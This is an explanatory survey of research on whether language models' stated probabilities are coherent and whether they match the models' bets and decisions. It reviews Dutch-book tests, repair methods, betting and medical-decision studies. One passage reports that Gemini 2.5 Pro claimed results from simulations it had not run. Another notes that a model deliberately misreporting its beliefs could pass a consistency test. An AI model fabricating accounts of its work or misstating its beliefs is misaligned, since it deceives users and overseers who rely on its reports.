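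GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too small to explain these results. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as high.

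The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

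Questions with more logical connections between them led to more incoherence. When the researchers asked about two stocks together and added joint events such as "A falls in this range and B in that one", the profit rose by 0.0024. Part of that rise could be due to the larger number of events, so they also compared linked sets, in which the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events, with unlinked sets of the same size. The profit was higher for the linked sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 in a similar test with two days.

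Irrelevant details had a larger effect. The researchers added a note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, and some increased the profit about tenfold. One of the worst was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". A note like this could cause incoherence by pulling every answer toward 0.7, which would raise the probabilities of an unlikely event and of some events that exclude it, making their sum too high.

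### Earlier tests and a possible explanation

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found a pattern in such errors. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal 0. Sums with as many positive as negative terms, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), averaged close to 0. Sums with one extra positive term, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), were too high, and those with two extra were higher still. People show the same pattern. Larger models had smaller errors, but none of the four was fully coherent.

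Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the model has coherent underlying probabilities but that its answers shift toward 0.5. Suppose it estimates a probability by simulating eight cases, adding one success and one failure, and taking the proportion of successes. An underlying probability of θ then produces an average answer of (8θ + 1)/10, or 0.8θ + 0.1. The extra 0.1 cancels in the first sum but remains in the second, which averages 0.1 instead of 0.

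On this account, an interpreter could recover θ by subtracting 0.1 from the average answer and dividing by 0.8. But the data fit about equally well with a rival theory in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases. Even an agent that always answered 0.5 would produce the same pattern of errors, so the pattern alone doesn't show that there is a θ to recover.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested models' forecasts against ten logical rules, using questions from prediction markets and news articles. It counted a failure when the answers were at least as incoherent as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation rule on 58% of the market questions. Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. Models with larger violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and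 B) also tended to make worse forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions.

Some newer models do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models records such as a news source's past accuracy, and asked how likely a new claim was to be true. In separate conversations, it asked how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful or careless. If those answers are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, the claim should have a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probabilities calculated this way by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

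The result also depends on how we read the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. When they used the token probabilities of "yes", the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.293 on average and was usually too low. When they used the probabilities the model stated, the average difference was 0.122 and the average sum was too high. The direction in which we should correct this model's answers therefore depends on which kind of probability we use.

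### Coherence over time

A model's probabilities may be coherent at each moment yet change over time in a way that a trader can exploit. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar et al., 2026) defines coherence over time as agreement between a model's current prediction and the average, under its current probabilities, of its predictions after new evidence.

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6. It assigns equal probability to a wet or dry forecast tonight, and it would move to 0.9 after a wet forecast and to 0.5 after a dry one. Its expected later probability is therefore 0.7, so it is incoherent over time. A trader can buy a ticket from it now for 0.6 that pays 1 if it rains, then sell the ticket back after the forecast, gaining 0.3 if the forecast is wet and losing 0.1 if it is dry. If the trader also bets 0.2 at even odds on a dry forecast, the total profit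 is 0.1 either way. Reason and colleagues show that if D is the gap between the current and the expected later probability, a trader can take at most D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth in this way, which is about 9% in this example.

They tested statistical models that choose which data to collect. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues found violations of this kind of condition in language models and reduced the violations with further training.

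In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' updates with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct new probability from the old one and the likelihood of the evidence. They invented protein classes, told each model how likely every experimental result was for each class, and asked for new probabilities after each experiment. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was more than 30 percentage points below an ideal agent's. With reasoning, newer models came very close to the right answers. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it hadn't run. When it could run code, it closely approximated the correct probabilities.

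These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule to numbers in a prompt, but they don't show that the models' own opinions follow it. A version of the game Twenty Questions comes closer to testing that, because it uses the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal. Reasoning helped there too, but only the best model's updates stayed mostly consistent for as many as ten questions.

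Filbry and colleagues also tested probabilities for related events without new evidence. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make its later ones consistent with them, so coherence within a chat is weak evidence that the weights store a single set of credences.

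### Repairing the probabilities

We can repair an incoherent set of credences by projecting it, which means replacing it with the nearest coherent set. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved that a suitable projection makes an incoherent forecast more accurate whatever happens. The paper measures inaccuracy with a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that forecasters expect to be lowest if they report their actual credences. Squared error is proper. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same reports have expected penalties of 0.48 and 0.47, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

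By the theorem, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No set of probabilities has a lower total penalty than a coherent set in every outcome. According to *Scoring Rules and Coherence* (2008), de Finetti had given a geometric argument for squared error.

We can treat a set of n probabilities as a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of these outcome points, so they fill a shape with the outcome points at its corners. Moving from an incoherent point to the nearest coherent one brings us closer to every corner. The squared distance to a corner is the penalty in that outcome, so the move lowers the penalty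 whatever happens. Predd and colleagues extend the argument to other scoring rules by giving each its own measure of distance.

The projection used to find the nearest coherent probabilities has to match the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.89 and no rain 0.01. The table uses squared error to compare three ways to make these probabilities coherent.

| Repair | Rain | No rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
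|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.772 |
| Nearest by squared distance | 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.007 | 1.767 |
| Repair that matches the logarithmic score | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 1.866 |
| Divide each number by their total | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 1.956 |

Only the squared-distance repair lowers this penalty in both outcomes. Paleka and colleagues base their measure of incoherence on the logarithmic score, another proper rule. Their method gives the repair in the third row, which is guaranteed to improve on the original by that score.

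Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities may not reduce squared error if nearness is measured by the distance that equals the trader's profit, because that distance depends only on the largest change. In the stock example, suppose the model had also given 0.50 to an unrelated event. Raising that to 0.51 would leave the largest change at 0.011, so the new set would still count as nearest. But if the unrelated event didn't happen, raising its probability would add more squared error than repairing the other three numbers removed.

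A guaranteed improvement can also be very small. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, found inconsistencies among its answers and adjusted them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustments, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Even on the rules used, the adjustments didn't always remove all the inconsistency. For example, if a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a question, adjusting each answer toward the next gives about 0.55 for the first wording and 0.65 for the second, which are still 0.1 apart.

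### Averaging, embeddings and training

Averaging repeated answers removes random variation. If a model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50 on one run and 0.50 and 0.45 on another, the averages add up to 1. But averaging hardly helped GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were the same on all five runs.

Potash used three wordings of each question to separate variation between wordings from lasting incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large mismatches on average, but GLM's mostly canceled out across wordings, while Gemini's remained. When Gemini's mismatch was large, the probability calculated from its separate answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. When Claude Haiku 5.5's mismatch was large, its direct answer was more accurate on average. The answer we would want to correct therefore depends on the model, which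 projection doesn't take into account.

Another approach is to look for better probabilities inside the model. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) took Gemma 2 9B's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the network, for questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5, and for the opposite questions, such as the chance of not rolling a 5. They trained a second network to compress each embedding into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Reversing the sign of the first number, z, before reconstruction had to produce the embedding of the opposite question. They interpreted z as the logarithm of the odds, so the recovered probability P is e^z/(1 + e^z), and reversing the sign of z turns P into 1 − P. The training didn't use the true probabilities or the ones Gemma stated.

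On 480 new questions, the recovered probabilities of an event and its opposite had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.038 on average, compared with 0.137 for the stated probabilities. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate. Their correlation with the true probabilities was 0.733, compared with 0.729 for the stated ones, and their average squared error was slightly higher. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum made them more coherent than the recovered ones, with a similar error. So the experiment found information about probability in the embeddings, but it gives little reason to think that the recovered probabilities are the model's real credences and the stated ones are distortions.

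Training can make a model more coherent, but sometimes by making its answers uninformative or extreme. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader that looked for Dutch books. This cut the trader's profit from negations by a factor of about 100, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model became nearly coherent while giving most claims a probability close to 0 or 1. A model that is certain of everything can easily be coherent, so we can't assume that such training reveals credences the model already had.

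### Which credences an incoherent model has

The theorems of Savage and Jeffrey assign credences that form a probability function. If a model's answers are incoherent, no probability function fits them, and an interpreter who wants one has to change some of the answers. The interpreter can choose the nearest coherent set, but the table of repairs shows that which set is nearest depends on how we measure distance. The answers don't determine which repair to use, and the choice can change which bets the model should accept. Suppose it could take a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 50 if it doesn't. Accepting requires a credence in rain of at least 50/51, or about 0.98, so the model should accept if its credence is 0.989 and refuse if it is 0.94 or 0.966.

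The model may also never act on the repaired number. In the stock example, a model that acts on its stated 0.8167 will buy a ticket on the whole range for 0.81, while one that acts on the repaired 0.806 will refuse. If the model keeps buying at that price, the original number predicts its choices better, even though it is incoherent with the model's other stated probabilities. Asking all the questions together has a similar problem. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when given all 14 at once, but it may not use those answers when a user asks only one question.

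The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that becoming more coherent is beneficial even for someone who never becomes fully coherent. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates this with Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. If he sells one ticket on each outcome, priced at his credence and paying 1 if that outcome occurs, the buyer is guaranteed a profit of 0.3 per ticket. The total squared error of his credences is 0.68 whichever way the coin lands. If he raises both credences to 0.3, the guaranteed profit falls to 0.2 and the error to 0.58. At 0.5 each, they are 0 and 0.5. On this view, credences can be useful and close to rational without fitting a probability function, so an interpreter doesn't have to deny that a slightly incoherent model has credences.

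Konek agrees that partial coherence has value but doubts that protection from Dutch books measures how well credences guide action. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He can choose an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he uses his credence of 0.2 in heads, he picks the second option, which pays 4.6 on average. If he moves to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 each, he picks the first, which pays 3.8 on average. He should have kept his credence in heads and raised his credence in tails to 0.8. Staffel doesn't claim that moving to the nearest coherent set is always best, and Joshua's evidence gives him a reason to choose a different one. An interpreter could similarly use the evidence in a model's prompt to decide which answer to change.

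Staffel's reply works best when the incoherence is small. In the stock example, changing each answer by about 0.011 makes the set coherent, so the choice between the original and repaired numbers matters only for decisions whose threshold falls between them. For Mistral Small 3.2, on average, at least one of the 14 answers has to change by about 20 percentage points. A change that large would alter many ordinary decisions, and the interpreter would need evidence from the model's choices to decide which number, if any, is its credence.

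## Whether stated probabilities predict bets and decisions

A model can state coherent probabilities without acting on them. To test this, researchers ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, then compare the two. The comparison requires some assumption about the model's utilities. Early studies told the model which utilities to use, while later studies introduced tests that hold for almost any utilities.

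### Bets against a market

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave seven models 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They recorded the probability each model stated, and also its token probability for "T" when it had to answer T or F. In a new conversation, they gave the model $100, told it the market's probability, and asked for a bet.

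The model should bet on an event when its credence is above the market's probability, and against it when its credence is below. If a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents, a model with a credence of 0.7 should bet against the event even though it thinks the event is likely. The right amount depends on the utility function, which the prompt specified. If every dollar is worth the same, the model should bet the whole $100 on the underpriced side. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the model should follow the Kelly criterion and bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on "yes" when its credence p is above the market's probability m. With a credence of 0.554 and a market probability of 0.454, it should bet $18.30.

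As a check, Pal and colleagues first offered bets on a fair coin that the market priced at 25% or 75%. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, and three also bet the right amount every time. The models did much worse on the Metaculus questions. No model chose the side favored by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the right amounts than betting nothing would have been.

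We should expect some of these mismatches with token probabilities, because a model that gives its best guess may answer "T" almost every time with a credence of only 0.6. If the market's probability is 0.7, the model is right to bet against the event, but its token probability is close to 1, which makes the bet look inconsistent. This doesn't explain the mismatches with stated probabilities.

Only the betting prompt included the market's probability, so a model might have treated that number as evidence. But a model that moves partway from 70% toward a market probability of 45% is still above 45%, so it should bet less on the event but stay on the same side. Risk aversion would also make the bet smaller without reversing it. Random variation can't explain most of the reversals either, because each model's choices of side under the two utility functions correlated at about 0.9. The models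 therefore chose sides consistently, but on some basis other than the probabilities they had stated earlier. They may have formed a different estimate when told to act as an expert trader, or followed a habit such as betting against whatever the market favored. Asking for a probability again after showing the market's number would help distinguish these explanations.

Two further experiments involved no payoffs. In one, models could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure of an answer to a trivia question. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. The researchers assumed only that a more confident model should search less and keep its answer more often. Most models did so to some extent, but the rank correlation between Mistral Small's stated confidence and its decision not to search was close to 0. When users challenged their answers, the rank correlation between token-based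 confidence and keeping the answer was 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Better-calibrated models were only slightly more consistent, though seven models are too few to establish whether calibration and consistency are related. Pal and colleagues suspect that the inconsistency has two causes. The questions may not measure the confidence that a model acts on, and the model may have no fixed confidence to measure.

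Another betting study used even odds, so there was no market probability for the models to follow. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six others would answer math and logic questions correctly, and to stake between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction. The predictors were right on 74% of predictions with stakes of up to 1,000, and on 168 of the 170 with stakes of at least 40,000. Timing may explain part of this, because the predictors became richer and more accurate as the game went on. But average accuracy in the last round was only 87%, so the largest stakes probably reflected higher confidence. Todasco didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell whether stated probabilities would have matched the stakes.

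### Tests that work for any utilities

A model's bet may not match its stated probability because the model didn't have the goal the prompt gave it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore look for patterns that would count against the stated probability whatever the model's goal was.

They define a near-rational agent, which doesn't have to choose the best action every time. It picks the probability q_a of taking each action a so as to maximize

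Σ q_a × EU(a) − C(q),

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility by the agent's own credences. C is a cost that depends only on the probabilities q, and it must be strictly convex, which ensures that there is a single best set of probabilities. Different costs describe different kinds of imperfection. One choice of C gives the temperature formula from the discussion of next-token probabilities, with expected utilities in place of logits. Another penalizes departures from a default policy, much as developers penalize a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. The definition also covers every random utility model.

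The first test checks whether the stated probability captures all of the agent's beliefs about the outcome that affect its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 30% is its credence for every patient, each action has the same expected utility for all 200. A near-rational agent must then diagnose each patient with the same probability, whatever its utilities. Which patients it diagnoses would be random, so the disease should be about equally common in the two groups. If 45 of the diagnosed patients have it and 15 of the others do, the model used information that the stated 30% left out. A larger penalty on missed cases would lead the model to diagnose more patients, but it wouldn't help the model identify which patients have the disease.

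This argument requires the utilities to be the same for every patient. Otherwise we could explain any decisions without any beliefs about disease, by supposing that the model likes diagnosing the patients it diagnosed. Yamin and colleagues therefore let utility depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. They point out that no observation could distinguish a belief that chest pain indicates disease from a taste for diagnosing people with chest pain, so they count whatever helps the model identify sick patients as part of its belief.

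That convention is reasonable, but it can mistake a model's values for knowledge. Suppose a model cares more about missed diagnoses in young patients, and its stated probabilities don't account for age. Its decisions would then depend on age, which helps predict disease, so the test would suggest that the model knew more than it had stated.

A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass this test. So would a model that stated exactly the right probabilities and then ignored them, because its decisions could not add any information to them. The second test is therefore whether choices shift systematically with the stated probability. With two actions, the model should diagnose the disease more often as its stated probability of the disease rises.

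Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, and deferrals may rise and then fall as the stated probability increases. Their test therefore uses d_a, which is how much better action a is when the patient is ill than when healthy. The average of d_a, weighted by how often the model takes each action, should rise with the stated probability. For example, let d_a be 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If the shares of these actions go from 80%, 15% and 5% to 50%, 30% and 20%, the average rises from 0.125 to 0.35. The researchers don't need to know the values of d_a, because they check whether any values would make the average rise throughout.

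If a model passes both tests, its behavior provably matches that of some near-rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities. Passing doesn't show that the model has those credences, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four medical settings. Two settings involved diagnosing heart disease and diabetes from real records. The other two used artificial cases of fever and infant crying, drawn from statistical models that a pediatric specialist had built. Every AI model failed the first test in every setting. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error of the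 prediction.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

A negative figure means that adding the decision made the prediction worse. Outside heart disease, the decisions of the three stronger configurations added little information beyond their stated probabilities. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures, so miscalibration alone doesn't explain them.

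On the second test, choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations of model and setting. In six others, the results were compatible with no shift between some levels of stated probability, and Llama's choices about fever shifted slightly in the wrong direction. Models that did well on these two tests didn't necessarily state coherent probabilities, so testing for coherence can't replace looking at decisions.

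### Predicting sixteen responses from one number

Smolin and Wilder treat the stated probability as only one measurement of a latent belief, an unobserved number that they infer from many responses and use to predict other responses. In their three domains, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is a werewolf, or whether one condition in a social science experiment produced a higher average result than another. Each domain has 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case.

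Three prompts ask how likely the event is, using a number, a verbal scale and a set of ranges. One asks for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 present the decision in three ways:

- The prompt tells the model to act if the probability is at least 1/(r + 1).
- The prompt makes failing to act on a real case r times as costly as acting on a false one.
- The prompt offers a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't.

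The values of r are 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. An agent that takes the costs and points at face value faces the same decision in all three versions with the same r.

Let z be the latent belief, from 0 to 1. The model of each yes-or-no decision is

ln[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)],

where β is positive. A larger β means a sharper switch from "no" to "yes" as z rises. The model is equally likely to give either answer when ln[z/(1 − z)] = −α/β, and that value of z is its tipping point. Stated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters zφ and (1 − z)φ, so they average z and vary less when φ is larger. With z = 0.6 and φ = 20, for example, their standard deviation is about 0.11.

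After fitting these curves to one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder tested them on new cases. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two latent numbers or more flexible curves didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

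In a stricter version, the researchers left out a whole domain and one way of presenting the decision. They fitted a shared curve to the remaining data, positioned it using the threshold in the new instructions, and used it to predict the decisions they had left out. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models. Separate habits for each prompt wouldn't explain this, because the researchers had no examples from which to learn those habits.

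For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other responses gave together. This is compatible with the results on Metaculus bets because the two studies set different tasks. Smolin and Wilder mainly test whether a model acts more readily in cases where it states a higher probability, which may be easy when the sample includes both a healthy young adult and an elderly patient with diabetes. A bettor has to compare its probability with a particular price, and a modest shift in that probability can reverse the bet.

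Their fitted tipping points provide a test closer to the betting task. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the nine models, they were close to the thresholds in the instructions. For weaker models they were further off and depended on the presentation, with a bet often requiring a higher z than an equivalent instruction about thresholds or error costs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily produce a probability and then apply the rule to it. The estimate of z was also more useful when it came from the same stretch of reasoning as the decision, so some of the belief may be specific to a particular conversation.

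### What the other answers show about a refused bet

The model in the earlier example gives an event a probability of 60% but refuses to bet on it at 2:1. If its credence is really about 0.25, it should also decline to act when the prompt tells it to act if the probability is at least one third, and it should choose a low probability range when asked for a range. The estimate of z would then be low, and the stated 60% would be an outlier.

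If the model dislikes losing or betting, it should follow the threshold instruction but refuse the bet, and its tipping point for 2:1 bets should be above one third in other cases too. Varying the odds can distinguish these two dislikes. At odds of r:1, the tipping point is k/(r + k) if a loss counts k times as much as a gain of the same size, and (1 + c)/(r + 1) if betting itself subtracts c units of value. The table uses k = 4 and c = 1, as in the original example of the refused bet.

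| Odds | Points at face value | A loss counts four times as much | Betting itself costs one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4:1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 9:1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 19:1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Both agents refuse the 2:1 bet at a credence of 0.6, and no amount of data about bets at those odds would distinguish them. At 4:1 odds and a credence of 0.45, the agent that dislikes betting accepts the bet, while the agent that dislikes losing refuses it.

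If the model has no stable credence, no value of z will predict its responses well, and β will be small. Suppose the tipping point for a bet is one third and z is 0.6. With β = 4, the model accepts the bet about 99% of the time, so a refusal needs an explanation. With β = 0.5, it accepts only about 63% of the time, so a single refusal would be unsurprising.

This method still can't always distinguish overstated probabilities from caution, because the scale of z comes from the stated probabilities. If a model overstated all its probabilities, its tipping points would be too high for threshold instructions, error costs and bets, but the same would be true if it were cautious in all three. A difference in tipping points between bets and threshold instructions is better evidence that the model dislikes betting, although it could also mean that the model misunderstood one of the prompts.

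### Whether models care about invented stakes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to penalties for wrong answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer earned 0. A model should answer only if its credence in the answer is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ is 1 and about 0.91 when λ is 10. However, models don't actually receive the points, so declining to answer may be weak evidence of a model's credence.

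Raising the penalty λ to as much as 100 barely changed how often the models answered. On very difficult exam questions with penalties of at least 10 points, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, but only 26% of its decisions followed the rule given that confidence. Having software apply the rule to the model's stated confidence would have raised its average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

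Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to turn uncertainty into sensible decisions, but always answering is sensible for an agent that gives the penalty no weight. The models' stated confidence also stayed about the same as the penalty rose, as a credence should, since a larger penalty isn't evidence about the answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the models didn't adopt the stated stakes as their own than that they lacked credences.

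Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, support this interpretation. They treat the stated probabilities as credences and infer the weighting of errors that best explains the decisions. If a model starts diagnosing a disease when its stated probability reaches 20%, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. In the same four medical settings, models struggled to describe the weightings that explained their decisions and to adopt different ones when a prompt specified them. However, the accuracy of the inferred weightings depends on how well the stated probabilities match the model's credences. If the model's credence is actually 40% when it states 20%, it treats a missed case as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

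A test that specifies the payoffs can therefore fail because the model acts on its own priorities instead. The two tests for near-rational agents avoid this problem. Instructions that give a probability threshold partly avoid it because they mention no payoffs, but they still work only if the model follows them.

### What kind of number the latent belief is

All three studies use events that either happen or don't, so one number is enough to describe a credence. With three outcomes, such as a trial that succeeds, fails or is inconclusive, it takes two numbers, and a decision may depend on either or both. Smolin and Wilder found no benefit from a second latent number, but a second number would add little when events have only two outcomes. They also note that their results cover only single decisions.

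A number can also predict behavior without being a belief. A model might count a patient's risk factors for kidney disease and use the count both to state a probability and to decide whether to recommend screening. The count would then predict both responses, even if the model never represented how likely the disease was. An interpretationist could accept this as a simple way of having a belief, while a mentalist would want to know more about what causes the responses.

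Every bet in the study pays if the event happens, and all the thresholds are one third or lower. A general inclination to act that varied from case to case could therefore produce much of the same pattern as a credence. Bets that pay if the event doesn't happen would distinguish the two, because a higher credence in kidney disease should make a model less willing to take such a bet, while a stronger inclination to act should make it more willing.

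*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, confidence stated on a ten-step scale always predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibrated token probabilities usually predicted the choice and the answer's correctness about equally well. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence as the models without reasoning.

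If a model shows an answer whenever its confidence passes a threshold, its confidence will predict that choice better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but hardly predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly measures readiness to commit to an answer.

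A mistaken credence could produce the same result. People who overrate their knowledge of geography will defend their wrong answers, so their confidence will predict their behavior better than their accuracy. To distinguish the two explanations, we could offer the model a bet that its own answer is wrong. If its 90% is a credence, it should accept only at odds better than 9 to 1. If the 90% instead measures readiness to show the answer to a user, it doesn't imply any specific odds. The concern is also weaker for the kidney patients and werewolves, because the model gives those probabilities without first having an answer to defend.

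### Newer models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on problems whose correct probability is known. Each prompt contained a table of past cases and their outcomes, and the model had to estimate the probability for a new case. In separate prompts, it had to choose a label for that case under nine sets of penalties for errors.

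Because the right probability is known, the researchers could divide the penalty for a bad decision into a part due to a wrong estimate and a part due to not acting on the estimate. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the penalty is 6 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed case. Labeling the case positive has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and labeling it negative has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so choosing negative adds 1. If a model states 0.7 and chooses negative, the extra penalty comes from not acting on its estimate. If it states 0.5 and chooses negative, its choice fits its estimate, and the extra penalty comes from the error in the estimate. A model that states 0.5 and chooses positive incurs no extra penalty, even though its choice doesn't fit its estimate.

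With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that led to losses on the simplest tables. On harder ones, most of their losses came from inaccurate estimates. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost a lot even on simple tables because its decisions didn't fit its stated probabilities. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, it chose the right label only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with reasoning. Some mismatches between stated probabilities and decisions may therefore occur because a model has trouble working out the best action, not because it lacks a credence.

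Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on such problems. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved its probabilities much more than its decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but had little effect on its probabilities. If both came from one credence, we would expect an improvement in either to carry over to the other. The decisions fitted the probabilities better when the number the model had just stated was in its context. This suggests that a stated number can guide a decision even if it was not the basis for decisions in other conversations.

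Models that agree about the probabilities may still bet differently. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four frontier models made similar forecasts of the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in betting discipline. To predict a model's bet, we would need to know something about how it bets as well as its forecast.

Beliefs and actions match less closely in games with hidden information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models failed to act on their beliefs about the game, whether researchers measured those beliefs from the models' statements or by probing their internal activity. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that a model's stated belief can disagree with the move it makes at the same moment.

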